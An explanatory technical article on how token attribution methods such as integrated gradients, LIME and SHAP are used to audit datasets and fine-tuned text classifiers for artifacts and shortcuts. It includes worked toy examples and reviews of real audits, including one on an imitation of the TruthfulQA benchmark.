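# Reliability of token attribution methods for auditing datasets and fine-tuned classifiers

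## What an attribution audit is and what it tries to find out

Token attribution methods are used to explain a language model's output for a particular text. They give each token in the text an attribution score, which is a number for how much that token contributed to the output. A token is a unit of text that the model processes, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. An attribution audit uses these scores, either text by text or summed over a whole corpus, to look for flaws in a dataset or in a model trained on it.

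Most such audits concern fine-tuned classifiers. A developer takes a language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which has already been trained on large amounts of general text, and trains it further on labelled examples to label new texts, for instance film reviews as "positive" or "negative". The resulting classifier may do well on test data by relying on patterns that have little to do with the task, because training favours any pattern that predicts the label, and test data from the same source usually contain the same patterns.

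### A rating inside a film review

A common benchmark for sentiment classifiers consists of film reviews from IMDB. The classifier should predict from the prose whether the reviewer liked the film, but some reviewers also write a rating such as "7/10", which reveals the label. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, built a program that searches for small edits that reverse a classifier's prediction. Their classifier, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, labelled 95.9% of test reviews correctly. One review praised its film throughout and ended with "7/10". Changing the 7 to a 4 was enough to make the classifier label it negative. Among 902 reviews where a very small edit reversed the prediction, the tokens that the program removed most often to make a prediction negative, relative to how common they are, were "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10".

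In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) edited the ratings in 100 reviews to see how often a BERT classifier's predictions changed. Deleting the rating changed 9% of the predictions. Subtracting it from 10, so that a 1 became a 9, changed 34%, and setting it to 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones changed 38%. Deletion probably has a smaller effect because the rest of the review usually supports the same label. They also checked whether attribution scores would have led an auditor to the ratings. Integrated gradients, a widely used attribution method, placed a number from 1 to 10 among its five highest-scored tokens in 78% of the reviews, compared with 1.7% when tokens were picked at random.

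A pattern like this is an artifact if it predicts the label only because of how the data were made. Pezeshkpour and colleagues define an artifact as a pattern that correlates with the label in the training data but would not in an ideal sample of the developer's intended task. The rating is a debatable case, since people who like a film give it high marks everywhere, not just in this dataset. Pezeshkpour and colleagues count it as an artifact because they take the task to be inferring sentiment from prose that does not already state the answer. Someone who only wanted to sort reviews would have no reason to object to it.

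An artifact that a trained model relies on is a shortcut. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes a shortcut as a decision rule that a model learned from its training data and that should fail once the data shift slightly. In the paper's ratings example, neither "3" nor "10" indicates a bad review on its own. Only "3 out of 10", with the tokens close together and in that order, reveals the label. This shortcut spans several tokens, but an attribution method scores each token separately.

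### Inspecting a classifier and comparing two datasets

Often the auditor already has a classifier, such as a toxic comment filter, and wants to know whether it works for the right reasons. Pezeshkpour and colleagues recommend running it on a validation set, preferably one with difficult cases, collecting the highest-scored tokens from each text and counting how often each one appears. The scores only identify candidate tokens, so the auditor then edits those tokens to see whether the predictions change.

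Auditors also use attribution to compare two collections of texts. The auditor trains a classifier to tell which collection a text comes from, then uses attribution to find which tokens the classifier relied on. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, analysed the training step as a statistical test. The auditor takes equally many items from each collection, labels them 0 or 1 by origin, shuffles them and sets some aside. The classifier learns from the rest, and its accuracy on the held-out items is the test statistic. If both collections come from the same distribution, the classifier has a 50% chance of being correct on each held-out item. The number of correct answers among n held-out items then follows a Binomial(n, ½) distribution, so for large n the accuracy is roughly normal with mean ½ and standard deviation 1/(2√n). The auditor calculates the probability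 of reaching at least the observed accuracy by chance, and rejects the hypothesis of a common distribution if that probability is below a chosen level, such as 5%.

With 200 held-out items, the 5% threshold lies at about 56% accuracy. With 10,000 it lies just under 51%, so a large test set can establish a difference too small to matter. A small one can miss a difference that does. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε, Lopez-Paz and Oquab put the chance of detecting the difference at approximately

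Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 at the 5% level. For a true accuracy of 55% this works out at about 41% with 200 held-out items and 94% with 1,000. Accuracy near chance is therefore weak evidence that two datasets are alike, all the more so because another classifier might have found what this one missed.

Accuracy above chance shows that the datasets differ, but not how. A score of 90% could come from a difference in subject matter, sentence length or the style of quotation marks. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking at the features the classifier uses, for example the weights of a linear model. A fine-tuned language model has no single weight for each word, so auditors use attribution scores instead. *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) does this with a BERT model trained to tell the TruthfulQA benchmark from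 a newly written imitation. The binomial calculation limits how often the test will report a difference where none exists, but it gives no error rate for the claim that a particular high-scoring token separates the two datasets.

### Association, reliance and artifact

An auditor who reports that a classifier "picked up on" a token may be making any of three claims. The first is that the token is associated with the label, or discriminative, meaning that it is more common in one class than in another. The second is that the model relies on the token, so its output depends on whether the token is present. The third is that the association between the token and the label is an artifact rather than part of the task. An auditor can establish an association by counting, but must run experiments on the model to establish reliance. To call an association an artifact, the auditor has to judge what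 the task is.

Research on natural language inference shows that words can be associated with labels in a dataset without a classifier relying on them much. The classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, a large dataset for this task, and their habits made words such as "no", "sleeping" and "cat" common in contradictions. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, found that a RoBERTa model that saw only the hypothesis got 70% of the labels right, against 91% for a model that saw both sentences. Many researchers had taken results like this as a sign that the full model relied on the same word patterns.

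To find out, Srikanth and Rudinger took 300 examples that a weaker model had already labelled correctly, which made them likely to contain such traces. They rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed, and left the hypothesis alone. A model relying only on the hypothesis would have given the same answer as before. The full model gave the new correct answer for about 73% of the rewritten pairs, ranging from 42% for neutral pairs rewritten as entailments to 90% for contradictions rewritten as entailments. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, ran a broader version of the experiment on ten datasets, swapping in random premises instead of rewriting them by hand, and concluded that reliance depends mainly on the dataset. Both experiments show that the premise affects these models' predictions, so an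 association in the data is not enough to infer reliance. The telltale words may still have some influence, and the experiments concern whole hypotheses rather than single tokens.

It is more common for a classifier to rely on a word that is not an artifact. A sentiment classifier, for example, should rely on "not". *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) explains this with two probabilities. A word's probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if another fitting word replaced it. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding it to a text with a different label would produce the label in question. The title "Titanic" in a film review has neither necessity nor sufficiency, because a favourable review stays favourable when the title changes. "Not" has high necessity and low sufficiency, so even a perfect reader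 has to consider it together with the words around it. A classifier's use of "not" is wrong only when it ignores the rest of the sentence. Pezeshkpour and colleagues apply similar reasoning to hate speech. They exclude the words in a hate speech lexicon from their list of suspected artifacts because those words do indicate toxicity.

Researchers disagree about which correlations are spurious. Gardner and colleagues argued in 2021 that in language understanding every simple correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts this position with a causal one, under which a correlation is spurious if it arises without a direct causal explanation. If an audit finds that a classifier relies on "not", it has found an artifact under Gardner's definition but a legitimate feature under the causal one. Even under the causal definition, the correlation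 between some tokens and a label is only partly legitimate. Negation can make one sentence contradict another, but Joshi and colleagues point out that crowdworkers asked to write a contradiction tended to negate the premise, which made the correlation stronger than the task alone explains. A single attribution score cannot separate the effect of negation's meaning from the effect of the crowdworkers' habit.

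### Faithful scores and plausible ones

Attribution scores bear more directly on reliance than on the other claims. They support a claim of reliance only to the extent that they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model's output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. They argue that nobody can judge faithfulness by inspection, because a person who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

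They illustrate the danger with an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions by trusting the sensible-looking highlights and doubting the others, even though the highlights would not show how the classifier reached its answers.

The confusion can lead an auditor to accept wrong scores and reject correct ones. High scores on "superb" and "dull" look right whether or not the classifier depends on those words. An auditor may reject high scores on full stops, even though a classifier may well depend on full stops and the audit is meant to find that sort of dependence. Comparing methods by eye doesn't help either. Bastings and colleagues show four common attribution methods applied to the same sentence and the same BERT sentiment classifier. One method gives the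 token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two give it the lowest, and the fourth gives it a middling score. A developer who suspected that the classifier associated certain names with good reviews could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, because they do not expect any method to be faithful everywhere. An explanation simplifies the model, so some inputs will always expose a mismatch between the two.

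### What a faithful score leaves open about the data

Even a perfectly faithful score describes the classifier, and can mislead an auditor about the dataset. One reason is that a model may depend on a feature that has no association with the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. If a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading, although age alone does not predict the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. In the simplest case, x₁ = y − x₂, where y is the label and the suppressor x₂ is independent of it. Adding x₁ and x₂ recovers y exactly, so the best linear model gives both features a weight of 1. Gradients, integrated gradients and several other popular methods assign importance to suppressors.

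The scale of a rating could play the same part in film reviews. A 4 is praise in "4/5" but not in "4/10". If both scales are equally common among good and bad reviews, "/5" has no association with the label, yet a classifier that reads ratings correctly has to depend on it. An auditor who saw its high attribution score and listed it as a discriminative token would be mistaken. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) proposes to call a feature important only if it has a statistical association with the target. By that definition the high attribution score is an error, even though it correctly shows that the classifier depends on "/5".

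The opposite mismatch occurs when a feature carries information that the model does not use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on US health survey data to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. They then computed two versions of Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit among features. The version that breaks the correlations between features gave body mass index no credit, because it is not an input to the model. The version that keeps the correlations gave it some, because it is correlated with features that the model does use. Chen and colleagues call these versions "true to the model" and "true to the data", and hold that the right choice depends on the question. In a text corpus, "masterpiece" and "10/10" might often appear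 together while the classifier depends on only one of them. The other would get a faithful score near zero, even though it would be far more common in positive reviews than in negative ones.

Randomness in training adds to the problem. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) compared explanations from 100 equivalent classifiers of French news articles. In the two short texts it plots, every token had some importance once enough classifiers were counted. A faithful explanation of any one classifier would have given an incomplete picture of the cues available in the data.

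Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, observe that research on interpretation often conflates auditing a model with learning about the phenomenon behind the data. Someone checking a toxicity filter before it goes into service is auditing a model and needs faithful scores. Someone comparing two datasets wants to learn about the data and uses the classifier only as a tool. If one dataset has curly quotation marks and the other has straight ones, the classifier can reach perfect accuracy on the quotation marks alone. Faithful scores would then point to the quotation marks and reveal no other difference between the datasets.

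## How attribution methods score tokens

A fine-tuned classifier first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. In the standard version of BERT, the list has 768 entries. The network's layers transform these lists, and the last layer gives each label a logit, a score that can take any value. A final function converts the logits into probabilities. An attribution method starts from a label's logit or probability and computes a score for each token.

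In the formulas, x is a text of n tokens, xᵢ is the embedding of token i, and xᵢⱼ is the j-th of the d numbers in that embedding. f(x) is the classifier's output for the label the auditor wants to explain.

Two toy classifiers make the methods easier to compare. Both take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 1 if a particular word is present and 0 if it is absent. The either-word classifier outputs min(1, x₁ + x₂), which reaches its maximum of 1 when at least one word is present. A sentiment classifier might treat "superb" and "masterpiece" this way. The both-words classifier outputs x₁x₂, which is 1 only when both words are present, as with the two halves of a rating such as "7" and "/10". The text to explain contains both words, so both classifiers output 1.

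### From a gradient to one number per token

The gradient measures how fast the output changes when an embedding changes slightly. For token i it consists of d slopes:

gᵢⱼ = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢⱼ

If the slope for xᵢⱼ is 2, raising xᵢⱼ by 0.001 raises the output by about 0.002. One backward pass through the network, as in training, computes the slopes for every token at once.

An auditor needs one score per token, not 768. Bastings and colleagues list three ways of shortening the gradient that earlier studies used, where Σⱼ means a sum over all d numbers:

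L1 norm: sᵢ = Σⱼ |gᵢⱼ|

L2 norm: sᵢ = √( Σⱼ gᵢⱼ² )

Mean: sᵢ = (1/d) Σⱼ gᵢⱼ

Suppose embeddings had only four numbers, and one token had the slopes (0.6, −0.8, 0.3, −0.1) while another had 0.1 four times. The first token has the larger L1 norm (1.8 versus 0.4) and the larger L2 norm (1.05 versus 0.2). But the first token's positive and negative slopes cancel, so its mean is 0, and averaging ranks it below the second token, whose mean is 0.1.

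The L2 norm of a token's gradient is the steepest slope in any direction. The mean reflects only the slope when all the numbers in the embedding rise by the same amount, and nothing in training makes that direction special. With BERT, Bastings and colleagues found that the norms located planted shortcuts far better than the mean did.

The norms are never negative, so they don't show whether a word supported the label or counted against it. In a review that the classifier labels positive, for example, "superb" and "dull" may both have large norms.

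### When the gradient is zero

The gradient of each word is 1 for the both-words classifier and 0 for the either-word classifier, where x₁ + x₂ is already 2 and the output stops rising at 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network of this kind to illustrate saturation. The zero gradients are correct, but they make both words look irrelevant even though nothing else in the text could have produced the output.

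Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, found saturation throughout a 22-layer network that recognises objects in photographs. They gradually brightened thirty random photographs from black to normal. The output for the top label always levelled off before full brightness, and for most photographs it did so at about a fifth of full brightness. The logits levelled off too, so the final conversion to probabilities was not the only cause. In a picture of a camera, most of the pixels with large gradients lay outside the camera, yet blacking out areas to the left of and above the camera slightly raised the probability of "reflex camera", from 0.994 to 0.997. Because this was an image network, the experiment doesn't show how common saturation is in text classifiers.

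### Gradient times input

A popular variant multiplies each slope by the number it belongs to and adds up the results:

sᵢ = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

The score's sign can distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the score implicitly compares the token with an embedding of zeros. It estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero and the slope stayed constant. For a linear model, the estimate is exact. For the either-word classifier, the score is again 0 because the slope is 0.

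The estimate can also be far too large. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a unit whose output is zero until its input reaches 10 and then rises with a slope of 1. An input just above 10 gets a score just above 10, even though the output is still almost zero.

"Gradient times input" does not always refer to the same calculation. In *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, Wu and Ong (2021) multiply each gradient by its input and then take the L2 norm of the products, which removes the sign. An auditor who sees only the method's name in a report cannot know whether a high score means support for the label.

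### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients as a remedy for saturation. The method needs a baseline b, a reference input that stands for "no information". It moves from the baseline to the actual text in m equal steps, computes the gradient at each step and averages:

IGᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − bᵢⱼ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂f( b + (k/m)(x − b) ) / ∂xᵢⱼ, with k = 1, …, m

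The exact definition uses an integral instead of the average. With a zero baseline and a single step, the formula reduces to gradient times input.

For the either-word classifier with a baseline of (0, 0), both words rise together from 0 to 1. The slope is 1 for the first half of the way, until their sum reaches 1, and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, so each word gets 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, which is exactly the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness:

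Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(b)

Completeness lets the auditor check the arithmetic. If the slope at the kink counts as 0, ten steps give each word 0.4, for a total of 0.8 instead of 1. A hundred steps give each word 0.49, for a total of 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they recommend adding steps if the gap is larger.

However, a correct total does not make the scores informative. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) raised the number of steps from 50 to 250 for a BERT sentiment classifier. The error in the total fell from 0.304 to 0.055, but masking the highest-scored tokens lowered the predicted probability by almost the same amount (0.352, compared with 0.345 at 50 steps).

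The baseline affects the scores more fundamentally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this with the both-words classifier. With a baseline of (0, 0), where neither word is present, each word gets 0.5. With a baseline of (1, 0), where the first word is already present, it gets 0 and the second word gets 1. Both results are correct. The scores from (0, 0) divide the credit for adding both words, while those from (1, 0) give the credit for adding the second word to the first.

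DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar and colleagues, also compares a text with a baseline, but passes the differences back through the layers in a single pass. It gives non-zero scores under saturation and takes less compute than integrated gradients. However, Sundararajan and colleagues showed with a small example that DeepLIFT can score the same text differently for two networks whose outputs are identical for every input. Integrated gradients avoid this problem because they depend only on the function that the network computes.

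### Removing words: LIME and SHAP

Another approach is to remove words and observe the output. The simplest version deletes one token at a time and records the drop:

sᵢ = f(x) − f(x without token i)

If a classifier outputs 1 when a text contains either of two words, and the text contains both, deleting one word doesn't change the output because the other keeps it at 1. Deleting both lowers it to 0. If the classifier outputs 1 only when both words are present, deleting either word lowers the output by 1, so the two drops add up to 2 although the output was only 1.

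LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes many random combinations of words instead. It records the classifier's output for each partial text and fits a linear model to the results by choosing the weights w₀, w₁, …, wₙ that minimise

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ ]²

The outer sum runs over the partial texts. In each partial text z, zᵢ is 1 if word i remains and 0 if it was removed. The score of word i is wᵢ, and w₀ is a constant. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) gives more weight to partial texts that resemble the original, where D is the distance between z and the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls as D grows. LIME also limits the number of words in an explanation to keep it readable. In the original version for text, a word's score covers all its occurrences, so two instances of "not" in a review share one score.

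Two words give four partial texts, counting the full one and the empty one. If all four have a weight of 1, the linear model fitted to the either-word classifier gives each word a score of 0.5 and has a constant of 0.25. It therefore predicts 1.25 for the full text, where the classifier outputs 1. Lowering the weight of the one-word texts to 0.5 and of the empty text to 0.1 reduces both scores to 0.2, although the classifier is unchanged.

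Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, criticised LIME's weights as heuristic and proposed SHAP, which uses Shapley values. Imagine adding the tokens to an empty text one by one in random order. The Shapley value of token i is the average change in the output at the moment it arrives:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of tokens that does not contain i. Here |S| is the number of tokens in S, and v(S) is the output when only those tokens are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the tokens in S arrive before i. In the either-word classifier, whichever word arrives first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each word's average contribution is 0.5.

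An exact calculation needs the output for all 2ⁿ partial texts, which is over a million for 20 tokens. Kernel SHAP therefore samples partial texts and fits LIME's linear model with different weights. A partial text with k of its n tokens left gets the weight

π(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from n. In a text of ten tokens the weight is 0.1 when one or nine remain and about 0.0014 when five do. LIME gives the most weight to nearly complete texts, whereas Kernel SHAP gives as much to nearly empty ones. The weights would be infinite for the full text and the empty one, so the method forces the linear model to match the classifier exactly on those two. The scores then add up to the difference between them.

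SHAP and integrated gradients both satisfy completeness but can still give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients assign the entire output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values assign 0.5 to each input, because the minimum stays at 0 until both inputs have been changed from 0 to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

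### What the scores measure

Both toy classifiers treat their two words alike, so each method gives both words the same score. These are the scores when both words are present and the baseline is zero:

| Method | Either-word classifier | Both-words classifier | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 | Effect of a tiny change in the word's number, per unit |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 | Estimated effect of removing the word, if the slope stayed constant |
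| Deletion | 0 | 1 | Actual effect of removing the word alone |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | The word's share of the rise from the baseline to the text |
| SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 | Average effect of adding the word, over all orders |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | Average effect of the word across partial texts |

If a reviewer gives the rating twice, deleting either mention alone may leave the output unchanged, so an auditor who relied on single deletions would miss the shortcut. Integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME would show that both mentions contribute, but they give 0.5 in both columns, so they do not show whether one mention would have been enough. To find out, the auditor has to delete the mentions separately and then together.

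Sequential integrated gradients looks different from masking one word at a time, but before rescaling it gives the same scores. Enguehard was concerned that moving all words away from the baseline at once produces meaningless intermediate sentences, so the method moves one word at a time from a baseline token to its actual embedding while the rest of the text stays fixed. Completeness then applies to each word separately, so before rescaling, a word's score equals the output for the full text minus the output with that word replaced by the baseline token. The method would therefore give both words 0 in the either-word classifier.

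### Choices left to the auditor

Gradient methods can score tokens using the gradient of either the logit or the probability. In a classifier with two labels, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit. This factor is the same for every token in a text, so it doesn't change how gradient norms rank tokens within that text, but it does affect comparisons between texts. The factor is 0.24 at p = 0.6 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so when probabilities are used, the texts the classifier is most confident about contribute least to a corpus total. For integrated gradients, the factor changes along the path and can alter the ranking even within one text. Consistent with this, Bastings and colleagues found that the choice changed the results of integrated gradients but made little difference to the other gradient methods.

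With three or more labels, a token can also raise a label's probability by lowering the logits of other labels, and scores based only on that label's logit miss this. For LIME, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that logits suit a linear model better than probabilities because they have no upper or lower limit, but the resulting scores are further removed from the classifier's decision.

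Common baselines for text are an embedding of zeros, the padding token that fills up short inputs, and [MASK], the token that hides words during BERT's original training. Sundararajan and colleagues favour zeros because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, though they concede that a text of zero embeddings is not a valid input. Enguehard objects that zeros or an untrained padding token might lie close to a word with a definite meaning, and prefers [MASK] because the model has learned to use it in place of any word. Replacing padding with [MASK] greatly improved integrated gradients in Enguehard's deletion tests. Some models, such as GPT-2, have no [MASK] token. Even in models that have one, fine-tuning on labelled texts normally does not use it, so it is debatable whether a text full of [MASK] tokens works as an input with no information for a classifier.

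LIME and SHAP require a similar decision, because the auditor can remove words by deleting them or by replacing them with [MASK] or an "unknown word" token. The number of partial texts also matters for LIME. Bastings and colleagues got better results with 1,000 than with 100, but little further improvement with 3,000.

**Number of steps.** For integrated gradients, the completeness check shows whether there are enough steps for the chosen baseline, but not whether the baseline was a good choice. Bastings and colleagues found that integrated gradients with BERT and a zero baseline located planted tokens no more often than gradient times input did, even with 1,000 steps.

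BERT and similar models split uncommon words into pieces, and each piece gets its own score. In one of Enguehard's examples, a review describes a film as junk food cinema "at its greasiest". The top fifth of tokens included the piece "gr" under integrated gradients and "ea" under the sequential version. Fragments such as "ka" and "el" also appear in Wu and Ong's word rankings.

An auditor who wants scores for whole words has to combine the scores of their tokens. BERT splits "7/10" into "7", "/" and "10". If these score 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, the rating scores 0.9 by addition, 0.3 by averaging and 0.5 by taking the maximum. Addition suits methods with completeness because it keeps the total for the text the same. With gradient norms, addition inflates the scores of words that split into many tokens.

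### Attention weights and training examples

In transformer models such as BERT, each layer has several attention heads, and each head assigns weights that determine how much information a token takes from every other token. These weights are convenient to use as attribution scores because the model already computes them, but a high weight in one head may have little effect on the output, and simple averages over heads have proved unreliable. When Wu and Ong traced attention weights back through the layers of BERT sentiment classifiers, the resulting ranking was little better than a random one at finding words whose deletion reduced accuracy.

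AT2, a method that Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) present in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learns how much each head should count:

sᵢ = Σₗ Σₕ θₗₕ Aₗₕ(i)

In AT2, Aₗₕ(i) is the attention that head h in layer l pays to token i, and θₗₕ is the learned coefficient for that head. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove random parts of many inputs, measure how the output probability changes, and choose the coefficients that best predict the changes. Scoring a new text then requires no further removals. AT2 was designed for models that generate text, so an auditor would have to adapt it to a classifier.

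*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which also works with text generators, splits the model's internal state into one part per input token. It carries these parts through all the layers to the output, where they add up exactly to the logit. To make this possible, it holds the attention weights fixed, so the scores leave out any influence a token has on those weights.

Instance attribution ranks training examples instead of tokens. One version resembles LIME but uses training examples in place of words. The researcher trains many copies of a classifier on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear model that predicts each copy's output on a given text based on which examples were in its subset. An example with a large weight had a large influence on that prediction. The auditor has to read the top examples and work out what they have in common, but this can reveal patterns that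 no single token carries, such as a high overlap between the words of two sentences.

### From single texts to a corpus

Each token score above describes a single text. To describe a dataset or a classifier's general behaviour, the auditor has to combine scores across texts, and which token ranks highest can depend on the rule used to combine them.

The sum of a token's scores reflects how much of the attribution in the whole corpus falls on it, while the mean reflects how much the token matters where it appears. For example, a corpus might contain 1,000 film reviews with five full stops each. Every full stop scores 0.02, and "7/10" appears once in 50 of the reviews with a score of 0.9. The full stops total 5 × 1,000 × 0.02 = 100, and the ratings total 50 × 0.9 = 45, so an auditor who ranks tokens by their sum will report that the classifier relies mainly on full stops. Ranking by mean score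 per occurrence puts "7/10" first, with 0.9 against 0.02 for full stops.

The total also depends on whether scores keep their signs. If the full stops' scores were only noise, equally likely to be +0.02 or −0.02, a signed sum over 5,000 of them would typically be within a few units of zero. With absolute values or gradient norms, the noise cannot cancel, and the total is 100 again. However, signed sums can hide real effects. If "not" scores +0.4 in half of its occurrences and −0.4 in the other half, its total is 0 even though the classifier uses it every time.

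Ribeiro and colleagues combine LIME's scores for each word by adding up their absolute values and taking the square root. The square root narrows the gaps between the words' totals but doesn't change their order, so the ranking still favors frequent words. Wu and Ong rank words by mean score and exclude those with fewer than five occurrences, because a word that appears once can have the highest mean by chance.

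Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, look for a rule that avoids both problems. They use anchors, a method that gives each occurrence of a word a yes-or-no verdict. A word is an anchor if the classifier's decision nearly always survives random changes to the rest of the text as long as that word stays in place. Some verdicts are wrong, and a very frequent word will collect many wrong ones. Mor and colleagues therefore compare a word's share of all anchors, P⁺, with its share of all non-anchors, P⁻:

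score = (1/r) × P⁺ − (1/r − 1) × P⁻

Here r is an assumed probability that an anchor is genuine. To apply this to the film reviews, suppose that they contain 100,000 words and punctuation marks, of which 2,000 are anchors, and that r is 0.25:

| | Full stop | "7/10" | A misspelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences | 5,000 | 50 | 1 |
| Times it is an anchor (sum) | 100 | 45 | 1 |
| Share of its occurrences (mean) | 0.02 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
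| Score from Mor and colleagues' formula | 5% | 9% | 0.2% |

The full stop ranks first by the sum, the misspelling by the mean, and the rating by the formula. The formula's ranking depends on r, however. At r = 0.5 the rating scores 4.5%, below the full stop, which stays at 5%. An auditor rarely knows how many anchors are genuine, so it helps to check whether the ranking holds for several values of r.

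A single list for the whole corpus can also hide differences between kinds of text. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) describes a detector for machine-written dialogue. The study grouped tokens by whether they pointed towards a machine or a human author, then listed the words that were unusually common in either group, both for all the dialogue together and separately for each dialogue act (the function of an utterance, such as a greeting or a request). Removing words on the separate lists lowered the detector's confidence in individual predictions more than removing words on the overall list did. In film reviews, an auditor could similarly rank tokens separately for short and long texts, or for opening and closing sentences, where ratings tend to appear.

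## Audits of real datasets and what they found

Researchers have used token scores to audit a benchmark, collections of reviews, hospital notes and a set of bad medical advice. They computed the scores in four ways, and their checks on the highest-scored tokens ranged from none to retraining the model without them.

### A benchmark and its imitation

Haimes and colleagues suspected that language models score higher on TruthfulQA partly because its questions appeared in their training data. TruthfulQA is a public set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The team wrote new questions in the same style and compared models' scores on the two sets. Some models scored as much as 16 percentage points lower on the new questions.

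Such a gap points to earlier exposure only if the two sets are otherwise alike, so the team tried to make them indistinguishable. In one of four tests, they trained a BERT classifier to distinguish old entries from new ones and evaluated it with five-fold cross-validation.

Early versions of the new set were too easy to tell apart from the original. To find out what to revise, the team trained a BERT classifier to distinguish the two sets and applied integrated gradients to it. High scores frequently fell on the full stops at the ends of sentences rather than on words. The scores were less useful than the team had hoped, so it turned to counting single words and two-word sequences in each set. It counted both the total occurrences of a sequence and the number of entries containing it, because some entries repeat the same phrase in every answer.

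Haimes and colleagues report that full stops "frequently" scored highest, but they don't give the share of entries in which this happened, and the claim is hard to interpret without a comparison. One of their examples asks how to get rid of a skunk's smell and lists four answers, each ending in a full stop. BERT splits the entry into 46 tokens, so five tokens picked at random would include at least one full stop 38% of the time. The team also did not test why full stops scored highest, for instance by deleting them. The full stops may even have reflected a real difference between the sets, since every answer adds one and the team advises matching the number of answers to make the sets harder to tell apart.

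Full stops also get high scores in other settings. The PyPI page for *Transformers Interpret*, the library the team used, shows scores for a sentence about Apple's new Macbook. For the label "sports", the full stop has the second-highest score, 0.47, just behind one of the two occurrences of "the", which scores 0.48.

On the finished dataset, the classifier was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The test found no significant difference between the two sets (p = 0.47). At least some of the puzzling scores came from a classifier that this accuracy figure doesn't describe, because the attribution sample in a slide presentation by Haimes and colleagues comes from an early version of the dataset. They don't give the classifier's accuracy at that stage. An accuracy of 80% would have been a reason to look more closely at the full stops, while one close to 50% would have left little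 for the scores to explain.

We also can't tell from the final accuracy whether attribution helped. The team compared sentence embeddings too, and found that the original entries were slightly more similar to one another than the new ones were. That result also led the team to examine word frequencies. The team did not measure how much each tool contributed to the finished set.

### Words that matter in only one dataset

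A classifier trained on film reviews might learn to associate the name "Spielberg" with praise. Unlike "great", the name would not help it classify restaurant reviews. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used this difference to search for shortcuts that nobody had listed in advance.

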